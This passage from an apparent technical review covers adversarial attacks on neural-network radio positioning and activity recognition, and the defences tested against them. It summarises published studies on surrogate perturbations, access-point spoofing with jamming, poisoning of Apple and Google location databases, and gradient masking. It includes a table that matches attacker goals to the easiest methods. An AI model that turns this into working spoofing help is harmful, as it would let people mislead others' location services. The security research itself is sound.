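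The study also tests physically constrained perturbations, which spread each change over neighbouring subcarriers, smooth it over time and match it to the usual correlation between antennas. The activity recognition success rates in the table are averages over perturbations from −40 to −5 decibels.

| Attack | NTU-Fi, no physical limits | NTU-Fi, with limits | CSI-Bench, no physical limits | CSI-Bench, with limits |
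|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | 53.5% | 27.1% | 75.4% | 19.3% |
| Transfer | 8.8% | 3.5% | 14.4% | 5.0% |

The limits cut the success rate by about half or more in every case except targeted white-box attacks on the CSI-Bench identification networks, where they raised it from 2.2% to 5.4%. Limits can't make the best possible attack stronger, so the increase is another sign that the search without limits missed effective perturbations.

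The results with limits are more realistic, but they are not an upper bound either. The smoothing rules out jagged patterns that FooLoc's attacker can produce by setting each subcarrier's weight separately. But the limits also permit some changes that a single-antenna transmitter could not produce, because they do not require it to apply the same factor at every receiving antenna. The researchers acknowledge that they have not checked the limits against real radio attacks.

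### A surrogate trained in a different place

The CSI study gave the surrogate and target the same training data. *Channel Effects on Surrogate Models of Adversarial Attacks against Wireless Signal Classifiers* (Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues, 2020) simulates an attacker who must collect training signals from a different position than the target's. The target is a radio that shares a frequency with another user and transmits only when its network classifies the channel as idle. The attacker wants it to transmit while the other user is active, so the perturbation must make that user's signal look like noise. The attacker labels its recordings by listening for whether the target transmits.

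Kim and colleagues put the target at a distance of 1 from the signal source. The attacker stayed 0.5 from the target and was 0.5, 1, 1.12 or 1.5 from the source. In their model, the signal's average amplitude is 6.5 times as high at a distance of 0.5 from the source as at the target, and a third as high at 1.5. The target's classifier and the surrogate were both CNNs that classified 16 signal samples at a time.

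The attack's peak success rate, which the paper shows only on curves, fell as the attacker moved away from the source. Kim and colleagues conclude that training the surrogate on signals with a different distribution severely limits the attack. But the attacker at distance 1, whose training signals had the same distribution as the target's, did worse than the attacker at 0.5, whose signals were much stronger. Stronger signals seem to have helped the surrogate more than a matching distribution did.

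At first, the attacker knew the exact signal at the target's receiver and used the surrogate only to compute the gradient. When it had to use the signal at its own receiver instead, the attack was less successful than the other methods tested, and increasing its power made it even less successful. FooLoc's attacker similarly substitutes downlink CSI for uplink CSI, but both describe the same path. In the simulation, the signals reached the attacker and the target over separate paths with independent random fading.

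Changing the surrogate's architecture made almost no difference, although Kim and colleagues tried only a modest change, adding hidden layers to a very small network. The attacker's listening location had a larger effect in this simulation.

### Perturbed Wi-Fi packets

Li and colleagues, whose measurements supported FooLoc's multiplication model, also used that model to attack networks that recognise activities and identify people. They assume that the attacker has installed malicious firmware on the access point, which scales the training symbols in every packet it sends. Because the attacker can't know what a person will do next, Li and colleagues compute one universal set of scaling weights for each false output they want. They use the Carlini-Wagner attack and add recorded noise so that the weights work under varied conditions.

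The attacker also needs CSI, from either a public dataset or its own receiver in the room. For the white-box attack, Li and colleagues assume the system uses a pre-trained network that anyone can download. If it does not, the attacker trains a surrogate for the same task, with its own architecture and data.

Li and colleagues transmitted the altered packets in an apartment, in an office and on a balcony, with 35 volunteers in all. The targeted attacks succeeded 90.47% of the time on activity recognition and 83.83% on user identification. Without an attack, the networks gave the chosen false answer at most about 1% of the time. These are white-box results, because the weights were computed on the target networks. They show that a universal perturbation can still work after transmission, but not how well weights computed on a surrogate would have worked.

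*Zero-Knowledge Remote Adversarial Attack against Wi-Fi-based Human Activity Recognition* points out that the attack of Li and colleagues also requires the attacker to know how long a stretch of CSI measurements the activity network analyses, when that stretch begins and how often the system samples the CSI. In the paper's tests with a surrogate, the method worked well against some networks and poorly against others.

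Their own system, GRAW, avoids the timing problem by training a second network to imitate the surrogate's perturbations from only the five most recent CSI measurements. The attack is "zero-knowledge" in that the attacker doesn't need to know the target network or its input, but the attacker still needs labelled CSI of the relevant activities. In a radio test, GRAW cut the target's accuracy by more than half with a perturbation 4 decibels below the signal, or about 63% of its amplitude. Li and colleagues, who computed their perturbation on the target network, limited it to 5%. The two studies define perturbation size and success differently, but a gap this large suggests that an attacker without the target's parameters needs a much stronger and more noticeable signal.

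### What should hold for positioning

The high transfer rates for device identification probably won't carry over to positioning. A transmitter's hardware flaws stay with it wherever it goes, and the LoRa networks extract features in a way designed to remove the effects of the radio channel. An attacker can therefore train a useful surrogate on data collected from other devices on another day. A positioning network relies on the channel effects that the LoRa system removes, and these differ between buildings.

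For the same reason, the attacker's location should matter even more in positioning than in the simulation of Kim and colleagues. A channel that is busy at one receiver is also busy at others nearby, so a surrogate trained elsewhere still learns to tell busy channels from idle ones. But two access points may receive very different CSI from the same spot, so a surrogate trained at one learns a different relationship between signal and position than a model trained at the other. This fits the small gain that Huang and colleagues got from a surrogate trained at the opposite access point.

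Classification results are also a poor guide to how a positioning network responds to random changes. White noise made the LoRa network misidentify only 0.4% of packets, while random perturbations caused most of the positioning error in the indoor test of Huang and colleagues. A classifier's output changes only when the input crosses a decision boundary, whereas estimated coordinates can shift with any change in the input. A surrogate attack therefore gains less over random perturbations in positioning than in classification, even if the surrogate's gradients are equally accurate.

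Activity recognition may also be easier than positioning to attack from a single antenna. The GRAW paper compares its attack with an idealised version that could change the CSI at each receiving antenna separately. Using one signal for all the antennas required less than 2 decibels of extra perturbation. Attacks on positioning could need more, because a factor shared by all the antennas preserves the direction information in the CSI.

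The timing problem, by contrast, should rarely affect attacks on positioning systems. Many positioning networks use one measurement at a time, and a device that alters its own packets does not have to synchronise them with another device's.

The dependence on the target that Manoj and colleagues found should also hold for positioning, because it does not rely on classes. Even a poor surrogate can cause large errors in a positioning network whose output changes sharply with small changes in its input. The same surrogate may have almost no effect on a less sensitive network trained on the same survey, so a transfer result for one positioning network is weak evidence about another.

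## What an outsider can learn about a positioning service in use

In positioning experiments so far, researchers have trained the target networks themselves and decided how much the attacker would know. What an attacker can know about a service in use depends on how the service calculates locations and what its operator discloses. Three kinds of service matter here: the Wi-Fi positioning that Apple and Google offer to phone users, systems that building owners run, and cellular positioning under the standards of 3GPP, the body that writes the 4G and 5G specifications.

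### Apple and Google

Apple and Google each keep a database of Wi-Fi access points and their locations, built from data that phones supply. A phone that has a GPS position reports the identifiers of the access points it detects, and other phones then use those access points to work out their own positions.

Apple and Google do the final calculation in different places. *Surveilling the Masses with Wi-Fi-Based Positioning Systems* (Rye and Levin, 2024) explains that an Apple device sends the identifiers of the access points it has detected, receives their stored locations, and works out its own position. Google's server does the calculation for the device. According to Google's developer guide *Geolocation request and response*, a Wi-Fi request must include the identifiers of at least two access points and may include their signal strengths. The server returns coordinates and an accuracy radius,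 typically around 20 metres. The request has no field for CSI.

Neither company documents a neural network for this calculation. Apple's *Location Services & Privacy*, dated February 2026, lists GPS, Bluetooth and the crowd-sourced locations of Wi-Fi hotspots and cell towers, but not the method for combining them. Google's *How Location Accuracy improves location* lists similar inputs, plus motion and pressure sensors, and also gives no algorithm. In a 2018 talk, *How to achieve 1-meter accuracy in Android*, van Diggelen, Want and Wang of Google's Android location team partly credited "machine learning for Wi-Fi locations" for better indoor accuracy, but did not say what kind of machine learning it was. Either service may use a neural network somewhere, but an attacker would have to find that out before choosing a surrogate.

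Queries can fill some of the gap. Han et al. (2022), in *Location Heartbleeding*, used Google's interface to uncover the undisclosed algorithms behind it. (This is a different paper from *Loki*, whose first author is also called Han.)

### Systems that a building's owner runs

In these systems, the access points usually measure the device's signal, and a server computes the location. HPE Aruba Networking's *Central location services deployment guide* describes access points that send the signal strengths of nearby devices, and of one another, to a cloud service over an encrypted connection. The service calculates the positions and makes them available to the customer's software.

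Cisco sells a competing system. In conference slides, Cisco (2022) converts signal strength to distance with the formula for empty space:

$$d = 10^{\left(P_t - P_r - 20\log_{10} f - 92.45\right)/20}$$

Here $d$ is the distance in kilometres, $P_t$ and $P_r$ are the transmitted and received power in decibels relative to a milliwatt (dBm), and $f$ is the frequency in gigahertz. If a device transmits at 15 dBm on a frequency of 5 gigahertz and an access point receives its signal at −55 dBm, the device is about 15 metres away. The system draws a circle around each of three access points, using the calculated distance as the radius, and places the device where the circles meet.

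This calculation has no trained parameters, so anyone who knows the formula has what a white-box attacker needs and would gain nothing from a surrogate network. If a device lowers its power by 6 decibels and the system doesn't account for the change, the device seems twice as far from every access point, because $10^{6/20}\approx 2$. The slides show a simplified calculation, and the product may correct for walls and antennas, but a weaker signal would still make the device seem farther away.

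In a June 2025 article, Cisco says signal strength is adequate for finding which zone a device is in and recommends ultra-wideband radio for sub-metre accuracy. Ultra-wideband systems can compare when a signal reaches different access points, and they also use geometry to find the position. Cisco advises that every point on the floor have a strong connection to at least four access points. For a floor 200 feet square, its most accurate layout has 49 access points, compared with 25 for ordinary Wi-Fi.

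Time differences are also hard for a transmitter to falsify. A device that delays its signal delays it equally at every access point, so the differences stay the same. The false echoes of Huang and colleagues reach every receiver in the same way, so they should do much less damage to a system that uses time differences than to a fingerprinting network.

Han and colleagues, who designed Loki, cite Apple's iBeacon, Google's indoor maps and Cisco's system as commercial successes of indoor positioning. But the Google and Cisco documents describe signal strength, timing and geometry, not the CSI that Loki's target networks use.

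### Cellular positioning

In 5G, either the phone or a location server in the network can compute the phone's position. Alla and Loscri (2025) note in *Sec5GLoc* that in newer deployments the network often computes it from the phone's uplink signals.

Cellular positioning is the only kind of service for which official documents discuss neural networks in detail. 3GPP's Release 18 study of AI for the radio interface (TR 38.843) covers two ways of using them. In direct positioning, the model takes channel measurements and outputs a location, as the networks in the attack experiments do. In assisted positioning, the model outputs an intermediate value, such as an arrival time or the probability that the direct path is blocked, and a conventional method uses it to calculate the location. An attack on an assisted system would have to produce false values that the conventional method accepts, and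 that method may reject geometrically inconsistent ones.

The study relied on simulation. In factory halls where machinery blocks most direct paths, the models located devices far more accurately than conventional methods, but lost accuracy when test conditions differed from training conditions.

Release 19 moved from study to specification and gave priority to three arrangements. A phone can compute its own location with its own model, a base station can use a model to improve the measurements it reports, or the location server can compute the location from the base stations' measurements. The standards cover the signalling and data collection around the model and leave its design and parameters to phone makers and network suppliers. An outsider can therefore learn from the standards which measurements a model may receive, but not how the model processes them. The standards also do not show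 whether any operator has put such a model into service.

### The six kinds of knowledge

The table rates what someone could learn without the operator's help. If a service's documentation doesn't mention a neural network, the first two rows refer to whatever calculation the service uses.

| Knowledge | Apple | Google | Building owner's system | 5G with a neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Obtainable with effort: the calculation runs on phones that anyone can examine | Normally hidden: they stay on Google's servers | Normally hidden: they stay on a private or cloud server | Normally hidden on a network server; obtainable with effort from a phone |
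| Architecture | Obtainable with effort, from the phone's software | Obtainable with effort: Han et al. inferred the algorithms from queries | Obtainable with effort: suppliers explain the general method | Normally hidden: the standards leave it to suppliers |
| Training data or stored map | Obtainable with effort: Rye and Levin collected much of the map | Obtainable with effort: anyone can survey the same access points | Obtainable with effort: visitors can survey public areas | Obtainable with effort for downlink signals; the operator's uplink data is normally hidden |
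| Feature extraction | Obtainable with effort, from the phone's software | Normally hidden: only the input fields are public | Normally hidden: suppliers name the measurements but not the processing | Normally hidden: suppliers choose the processing |
| Live measurement | Obtainable with effort: a receiver near the phone hears the same access points | Obtainable with effort, for the same reason | Normally hidden: the access points make it | Normally hidden if base stations make it; available on one's own phone |
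| Query answers | Available: the interface required no account in 2024 | Available for a fee | Obtainable with effort: the interface is for customers, but an app may show visitors their position | Normally hidden: the operator controls access |

Even the black-box attackers in the main positioning experiments knew the feature extraction. It is normally hidden in building systems and 5G, where a network that uses CSI is most likely to appear. The black-box results in those experiments therefore probably overstate what an outsider could achieve.

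The consumer positioning services don't document any neural network, but they are cheap to query. Rye and Levin give Google's starting price in 2024 as $5 per 1,000 requests. At that rate, the 6,400 queries that Papernot and colleagues used to train their largest surrogate for models hosted by Amazon and Google would have cost $32.

### Imitating access points

An attacker can mislead a positioning service without knowing how it calculates locations. *iPhone and iPod Location Spoofing* (Tippenhauer, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2012; first appeared in 2009) describes an attack on Skyhook, the Wi-Fi positioning service that Apple's devices used at the time. The attack did not require knowledge of Skyhook's algorithm, which the company had not disclosed.

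Skyhook recognised access points by their identifiers, which all access points broadcast openly. The researchers took the identifiers of four access points in New York from a public database and broadcast them near an iPod in Europe. With no other Wi-Fi in range, the iPod reported that it was in New York. When genuine access points were nearby, the same attack made the iPod report no position, because the detected access points were too far apart for one device to be in range of them all. The researchers then jammed the genuine access points and broadcast the imitations on a free channel, and the iPod reported the false location again.

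An iPhone was harder to mislead because it also used cell towers to estimate its rough position. It rejected a false location in New York but accepted one about a kilometre away, which was within the error of the cellular estimate. Cell towers were much less accurate than Wi-Fi, but as a second, independent source they limited how far the attack could shift the phone's reported position.

Tippenhauer and colleagues concluded that such services were unsuitable for safety-critical uses unless their operators changed them. The researchers do not report a response from Skyhook. According to Rye and Levin, later researchers used imitation and jamming to mislead the services of Google, Apple and Microsoft as well.

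### Corrupting the map

Tippenhauer and colleagues also changed the location that Skyhook had recorded for one of their own access points. Skyhook updated its database from the requests that phones sent, so a misled phone could add false information to it.

Zhu, Han and colleagues showed in *WILD Attack* (2026) that this weakness persists. They had phones report imitated access points at a false location through the ordinary crowd-sourcing process. Google, Apple, the Chinese map service A-Map and the volunteer database WiGLE all accepted false reports. When the false reports conflicted with genuine ones, Google eventually moved the access points to the false location and Apple deleted them. The records stayed wrong or missing for at least four weeks after the false reports stopped.

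In one test, the researchers used the ride-hailing app Uber on an Android phone where GPS was accurate to about 115 metres and Wi-Fi to 12. After they changed Google's records, the app chose a pickup point 5 kilometres away. The phone treated the Wi-Fi position as more accurate because the access points were still nearby and their signals still strong. This kind of accuracy radius reflects signal quality and doesn't show whether the records are correct.

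Google acknowledged the report and began an internal review. Apple confirmed receipt and asked for more material. A-Map said it would consider the problem in future versions. WiGLE replied that it rates the credibility of its users and looks for large anomalies, although Zhu and colleagues had used newly registered accounts to alter its data.

### Collecting the map

Rye and Levin studied how much of Apple's map of access points a stranger could collect, without trying to change anyone's location. They found that a stranger could collect most of what an attacker would want. Apple's interface required no account, key or Apple device, and it did not check whether the requester was within range of the access points in the request.

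Researchers guessed the identifiers of Wi-Fi access points and queried Apple's server for their locations. Only about 0.25% of the guesses were right, which gave them 2.8 million access points. For each correct guess, the server also returned up to 400 neighbours, so that phones would need to send fewer queries, and these brought the total to about 491 million. Over a year, the researchers collected the locations of more than 2 billion access points. By repeating the queries, they could track travel routers and see access points disappear in Gaza and in the part of Maui that burned in 2023.

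A map of this kind gives an attacker the identifiers needed for imitation. It is much less useful for training a surrogate, because it records the access points' locations but not the signal strengths a phone would measure at each spot. An attacker could simulate those signal strengths, but Manukyan and colleagues found large errors when they tried something similar with cell towers in Rome.

Apple responded by letting owners opt out with a suffix on their network's name, and told the researchers that more changes would follow. SpaceX said it had begun randomising the identifiers of its Starlink routers in early 2023. GL.iNet, which makes travel routers, had no plans to randomise its routers' identifiers. Apple was still returning neighbouring access points when Zhu and colleagues ran their tests. At nine sites, they remotely found an average of 91% of the recorded access points that they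 could detect in person. They recommended that Apple stop returning neighbours or limit them to a very short range.

### Surrogate attacks on commercial services

None of AdvLoc, FooLoc, Loki or the false-echo experiments tested a surrogate attack on a commercial positioning service. Researchers had run such tests on commercial image classifiers by 2016.

*Location Heartbleeding* comes closer than any of the four. Han et al. reconstructed Google's algorithms from the service's responses and report a high success rate for location spoofing in dense urban areas, where the many genuine access points had made such attacks difficult. Knowing how the service calculated positions therefore helped them attack it. Zhu and colleagues list the attack among those that work without jamming. But Han et al. recovered the algorithms instead of training a neural network to imitate them, and they attacked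 by imitating access points, so the paper does not show whether a perturbation computed on a surrogate would transfer to a commercial system.

### How long an attack keeps working

A perturbation has an effect only while a device is transmitting it. The attacker computes it for a particular network in a particular room, and either can change.

Retraining makes stolen parameters outdated, but it may protect the operator less than it seems to, because an attacker can still use the old network as a surrogate. The old network has the same architecture and feature extraction as the new one, and much of the same training data. No surrogate in the main positioning experiments was known to be that close to its target. In the LoRa study, a surrogate with the target's design was almost as useful to an attacker as the target itself. Retraining on a different kind of data, such as measurements with random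 perturbations, changes the network more.

Moving furniture changes the CSI, which makes the operator's system less accurate and puts the attacker's surrogate out of date. The operator can repeat the survey whenever accuracy drops. The attacker has to get back into the building to record new labelled measurements, and may not know that anything has changed.

Extra receivers limit the attack partly because, as Alla and Loscri point out, an attacker cannot make a false signal arrive earlier than light would allow. The attacker can add delay, which makes a device seem further from a receiver, but cannot make the device seem closer to one receiver and further from another using this method.

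The information needed for an imitation attack stays useful much longer. Rye and Levin checked 10 million access points every day for a month. By the end, Apple could no longer locate about 8% of them, and only 0.06% had moved more than a kilometre. An attacker could therefore use a map several months old, whereas a surrogate trained on CSI might need a new survey after an office is rearranged.

### When jamming or imitation is the easier choice

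For most goals, an attacker has a simpler option than training a surrogate.

| Goal | Easier method | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a system from locating devices | Jamming | A transmitter on the right frequencies |
| Give someone else's phone a false location | Imitated access points, with jamming if genuine ones are near | Identifiers from the false location |
| Mislead many phones for weeks | False reports to the database | Identifiers from the area under attack |
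| Hide one's own phone from a network that uses CSI | Random false echoes | Control over the phone's transmitted signal |
| Make one's own device seem to be inside a permitted area | A relay placed inside that area | Brief access to the area, or an accomplice |

Researchers disagree about how noticeable the simpler methods are. Alla and Loscri call jamming "trivial but effective" and leave it out of their main analysis, partly because operators can often detect it. Zhu and colleagues also consider it easy to detect because it disrupts other communication. But in the Skyhook experiment, the iPod's simple interface showed no sign of the jamming. A phone's owner may see only a plausible location, while a network operator sees a channel stop working. Jamming therefore works better against an individual than against a building with technical staff.

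A model-based attack makes most sense when the device has to stay connected and appear at one chosen place, and the attacker cannot put a relay there. FooLoc was designed for roughly this situation, but its black-box test did not include a targeted attack, which the situation requires.

### The case for assuming a white-box attacker

One argument for defending against white-box attacks, even though a deployed system is hard to learn about, is that secrets leak and a system should be safe even when they do. Cryptographers have followed a similar rule since the nineteenth century, when Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Han and colleagues likewise defend the white-box setting as realistic.

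Secrecy is a weak defence for a positioning system that strangers can query or take apart, and consumer services offer some support for this. Apple has not officially documented its location interface, but researchers described in 2012 how it works and have used it since. Han et al. worked out Google's unpublished algorithms from queries. If a model runs on phones, as Release 19 allows, everyone who buys such a phone has a copy of it. If a supplier installs the same model in many buildings, one leak would expose them all. None of these is a known case of stolen positioning parameters.

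Adversarial training protects against white-box attacks but can reduce ordinary accuracy. It also doesn't prevent the attacks that researchers have carried out on real services. A network that resists every small perturbation will still accept a genuine measurement that an attacker recorded elsewhere, and it cannot detect that a database has the wrong location for an access point. An operator with a limited budget might do better to address imitation and false reports first.

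The comparison with cryptography is also imperfect because a positioning network has no key, the one easily replaced secret that Kerckhoffs left the defender. The closest equivalent is the live measurement, which changes from packet to packet and can't be learned from leaked parameters. A sensible test would therefore give the attacker the parameters, architecture and feature extraction, but not the receiver's measurement, and would allow only changes that a real transmitter can make. FooLoc's white-box experiments meet these conditions, using downlink CSI in place of the receiver's measurement, and most of their targeted attacks still succeeded.

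## Defences and the attackers they were tested against

Researchers have proposed several ways to make positioning networks harder to mislead, and most report much smaller errors under attack. But how well a defence works depends on the attacker. A defence that stops a perturbation computed for the undefended network may do little against an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows about the defence and computes a new perturbation to get around it.

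### How a defence can hide its gradients

Most white-box attacks follow the target's gradient, so a defence can seem to work by making the gradient useless, even though damaging perturbations still exist, an effect called gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences for image classifiers from one 2018 conference, all supposedly secure against white-box attacks, and found that seven relied on gradient masking.

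The corridor example shows how masking happens. The position estimate changes by 0.5, −0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 metres per decibel of the four RSS values, so a white-box attacker who can change each value by 2 decibels moves it 2.8 metres. If the operator first rounds every value to the nearest 5 decibels, a tiny change in a reading almost never changes the rounded value. Every gradient is then zero, so FGSM changes nothing and the system would look immune in a test.

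An attacker whose surrogate has no rounding step would still raise the first, third and fourth values by 2 decibels and lower the second:

| Access point | Reading, before → after | Rounded, before → after | Shift in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −64 → −62 | −65 → −60 | 2.5 m |
| 2 | −56 → −58 | −55 → −60 | 1.5 m |
| 3 | −70 → −68 | −70 → −70 | 0 m |
| 4 | −59 → −57 | −60 → −55 | 2.0 m |

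With rounding, the estimate moves 6 metres, more than twice as far as without it. Other readings would give smaller shifts, but the average over all possible readings is still 2.8 metres, so rounding gives no protection on average.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes two other causes of masking. Random changes to the network or its input make the gradient different at every attempt, and repeatedly feeding the output of one network calculation into the next can make the gradient extremely small or extremely large. To get around masking, attackers can leave out the rounding when they calculate the gradient, or average the gradient over many random draws.

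### Comparing white-box and surrogate attacks

A white-box attacker can also train a surrogate model, so if a surrogate attack with the same perturbation size does better in a test, the white-box attack in that test was weaker than it could have been.

| White-box attack | Surrogate attack | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Succeeds | The defence hides its gradients |
| Fails | Partly succeeds | Some real robustness, some hidden gradients |
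| Fails | Fails | Real robustness, or a poor surrogate |
| Succeeds | Fails | No robustness, only the secrecy of the parameters |

The first two rows follow *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020).

The 2018 study lists other warning signs. Single-step attacks may do better than many-step ones, random search may find perturbations that gradient-based attacks missed, larger perturbations may do no more harm than smaller ones, and even unlimited perturbations may not always fool the network. But Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found that a defence can show none of the warning signs and still fall to a tailored attack.

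The proper test is therefore an adaptive attack on the complete system, defence included. For a positioning system it could combine a random perturbation, a gradient attack through the defence, perturbations from undefended networks, and perturbations from a surrogate trained on the defended system's answers. Since an attacker needs only one of these to work, the error that matters is

$$E = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_a\,\lVert f(x_i^{(a)}) - p_i\rVert$$

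where $x_i^{(a)}$ is measurement $i$ after attack $a$ and $p_i$ is the true position.

No positioning defence from 2026 seems to have been tested this way, although surrogate attacks on other radio models have become more capable, as the GRAW paper showed in September. The survey *Secure Communications, Sensing, and Computing Towards Next-Generation Networks* (2026) calls for shared evaluation frameworks and public datasets, which would let readers compare results from different defences.

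### Training on attacks: SENTINEL and CALLOC

Gufran, Anandathirtha and Pasricha, in *SENTINEL*, combined adversarial training, which Wang and colleagues had used in AdvLoc, with a capsule network that locates phones from RSS fingerprints. An ordinary convolutional network may accept a face with its features in the wrong places, because it mainly registers which features are present. A capsule is a group of neurons whose joint output is a vector $v$ that describes both the strength of a feature and its position. A "squash" function keeps the vector's length below 1:

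$$v = \frac{\lVert s\rVert^2}{1+\lVert s\rVert^2}\,\frac{s}{\lVert s\rVert}$$

An input $s$ of length 0.5 gives an output of length 0.2, while lengths of 3 and 10 give 0.9 and 0.99. Lengthening an already long input barely changes the output's length, so a capsule network could unintentionally mask some of its gradients.

Gufran and colleagues trained SENTINEL on fingerprints from one phone and tested it with eight phones in five buildings. They perturbed the test fingerprints with FGSM, PGD and the momentum attack, changing up to 100% of the access points. They call the attacker grey-box because a rogue access point needs little information about the system. But all three attacks use the gradient of the model's loss, which an attacker needs the model's parameters or a surrogate to calculate, and the paper describes no surrogate.

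It is also unclear which network supplied the gradients. In a preliminary test, FGSM more than tripled the error of a nearest-neighbour system. Ordinary nearest-neighbour matching has no gradient for FGSM to use, so the perturbation presumably came from another model.

The researchers then used all eight phones to record attacks by real rogue access points over several weeks, and published the measurements as a dataset, RSSRogueLoc. In these "evil twin" attacks, up to five rogue access points each imitated one legitimate access point and blocked the original. The table gives each system's average error as a multiple of SENTINEL's.

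| System | Design | Simulated attacks | Real rogue access points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CALLOC | Attention network, adversarial training | 1.55 | 1.65 |
| AdvLoc | Residual network, adversarial training | 1.68 | 1.68 |
| SENTINEL without adversarial training | Capsule network | 2.82 | 2.27 |
| EdgeLoc | Capsule network | 2.83 | 1.91 |
| CNNLoc | Convolutional network | 3.13 | 2.34 |
| VITAL | Vision transformer | 3.50 | 2.80 |

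Adversarial training seems to matter more than the capsules. Both capsule networks trained without it did worse than AdvLoc, which has no capsules. Part of SENTINEL's lead comes from ordinary accuracy, since its best version had clearly lower errors than the other versions even without an attack.

CALLOC, an earlier system by Gufran and Pasricha, uses curriculum learning, in which training begins with easy examples and moves on to harder attacks. Its attention network gives more weight to the most useful inputs. Gufran's dissertation, *SPARK* (2025), presents curriculum training and capsule networks as two answers to the same security problem. CALLOC's error was about 8% lower than AdvLoc's under simulated attacks and 2% lower with real rogue access points. All of CALLOC's training attacks come from FGSM, so the curriculum does not prepare the network for an attacker who uses a different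 method.

SENTINEL's results also show one of the warning signs, because the error in the adversarially trained versions levelled off once $\varepsilon$ reached about 0.2. Gufran and colleagues take this as evidence of robustness. RSS values run from −100 to 0 decibels relative to a milliwatt, and the largest perturbation, $\varepsilon = 0.5$, is a 50% change. If that means half the full range, the attacker can change every reading by up to 50 decibels. Most readings at the two ends of a corridor probably differ by less than that, so the attacker could make one fingerprint almost identical to the other. Any accurate network, however it was trained, would then report the wrong end of the corridor. The levelling off therefore suggests that the three attacks failed to find stronger perturbations that existed.

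The real rogue access points avoid this problem because they do not depend on gradients. But there were at most five of them, while phones on one test route could detect up to 203 access points. The recordings are also the same for every system, and the paper describes no tuning of the rogues' power to mislead a particular network, so RSSRogueLoc tests an attacker who knows nothing about the model. A surrogate test would have taken little extra work, because Gufran and colleagues already had five other networks for the same buildings. They could have computed perturbations on each and applied them to SENTINEL.

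*Adversarial-Ensemble Kolmogorov Arnold Networks for Enhancing Indoor Wi-Fi Positioning* (Goswami, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) uses a weaker test. Its "spoofing" attack adds random noise to the RSS values and its "manipulation" attack scales them at random, so both are only random baselines. Under the noise, training on perturbed data reduced the average error from 2.07 to 2.03 metres, and combining the old and new networks reduced it to 2.01. These are gains of 2% to 3%, though the paper claims about 10% for the training alone. Huang and colleagues also trained on random perturbations, but they then ran their white-box attack on the retrained networks, which is much closer to an adaptive test.

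### Cleaning the measurement first

An operator can try to remove the perturbation before the measurement reaches the positioning network, without changing the network itself. *Secure Indoor Localization Against Adversarial Attacks Using DCGAN* (2025) does this for CSI with a generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces samples and a discriminator learns to tell them from genuine data. *TransGAN-Based Secure Indoor Localization Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) applies the idea to RSS. Its generator learns to turn perturbed fingerprints back into clean ones, and the method outperformed adversarial training, smoothing and an autoencoder on two public datasets.

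The CSI cleaner kept positioning accurate under two white-box attacks and one black-box attack. The complete system calculates $f(G(x))$, where $G$ is the cleaner and $f$ is the positioning network. An attacker may know all the parameters of $f$ without knowing that $G$ exists, so the strength of this evidence depends on whether "white-box" includes knowledge of $G$.

The corridor example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a cleaner has learned to remove exactly the usual pattern of changes, $u = \tfrac{1}{2}(1,-1,1,1)$, and lets every other change through. The usual attack now moves the estimate 0 metres instead of 2.8. But the cleaner has also given the system new weights:

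$$w' = w - (w\cdot u)\,u = (0.15,\ 0.05,\ -0.15,\ 0.05)$$

An attacker who follows the signs of these weights moves the estimate $2\times 0.40 = 0.8$ metres. The cleaner therefore reduces the shift from 2.8 to 0.8 metres, but the first test made it look perfect. An attack using a surrogate of only the positioning network would not have exposed this, because it would have produced the same pattern for the cleaner to remove. The surrogate has to be trained on the outputs of the complete system.

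The DCGAN study describes giving the cleaner samples that were already perturbed, which suggests that the attackers targeted only the positioning network. An attacker who includes the cleaner could still fail because placing one deep network after another can weaken the gradient, and such a failure would not show that the defence works. Because a good cleaner changes most measurements only slightly, an attacker can run it when calculating the estimate and ignore it when calculating the gradient, as with the rounding step.

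### Timing and geometry: Sec5GLoc

Sec5GLoc, by Alla and Loscri, checks the signals received at different base stations against one another. Eight stations in a warehouse of about 1,200 square metres record the echoes of a device's signal. A convolutional network extracts features from each recording, and the system adds the station's coordinates and the signal's arrival time relative to another station. An attention mechanism then weights each station, so a station whose signal doesn't fit the rest can have less influence.

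To simulate an attack, Alla and Loscri added a false path to the recording of whichever station normally had the most weight. The false path was half as strong as the main one and made the device seem 5 metres closer.

| Condition | Mean error |
|---|---|
| No attack | 0.58 m |
| False path at the most influential station | 0.81 m |
| Most influential station missing | 0.93 m |

In some cases the station's weight dropped from about 0.3 to 0.1, as intended. But losing the station altogether did more harm than the false path, so an attacker who could jam it would have no reason to spoof it this way.

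The reported error under attack for the version without attention is ambiguous. Its mean error was 1.37 metres with no attack, and Alla and Loscri write that its error under attack "jumped by about 1.38 m". This could mean that the error rose by 1.38 metres to 2.75 metres, in which case attention helped greatly, or that it rose to 1.38 metres, in which case the attack had almost no effect on this version. They also write that the estimates were strongly biased towards the false location, which favours the first reading.

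The simulated attacker used knowledge of the model only to choose which station to attack. The false path always had the same strength and timing, and the attack used no gradients, so the result cannot show whether Sec5GLoc masks its gradients. Alla and Loscri warn that an attacker who knew the model could craft better perturbations, for example by misleading several stations in a geometrically consistent way. They did not test this or train the network on attacks. A single transmitter would struggle to do this because any delay it adds is the same at every station, but several coordinated transmitters might succeed.

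### More receivers and more kinds of signal

Extra receivers help most when the attacker's changes are the same at all of them. A transmitter with several antennas can make the changes differ between receivers by beamforming, which sends more power in some directions than others. *A Beamforming Attack on Deep Learning-Based Spectrum Violator Localization* (Ezemaduka and Abouzeid, 2025) simulates an unlicensed transmitter that hides from a network of RSS sensors in a 100 by 100 metre area. The attacker knows the network's parameters and every sensor's position, and must keep a good connection to its own receiver.

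With eight antennas, the attack weakened steadily as the researchers added sensors, but even a sensor in every square metre left the error at up to three times its normal level. With sensors in only a tenth of the squares, the error rose to as much as five times normal with 16 antennas and more than ten times with 128. These figures cover only cases where the search for a beam pattern succeeded, and the simulation had no walls or reflections. Ezemaduka and Abouzeid compared the attack only with normal transmission. Their description of the training data includes no deliberately shaped beams, so a random beam might also have caused large errors. They leave surrogate attacks to future work.

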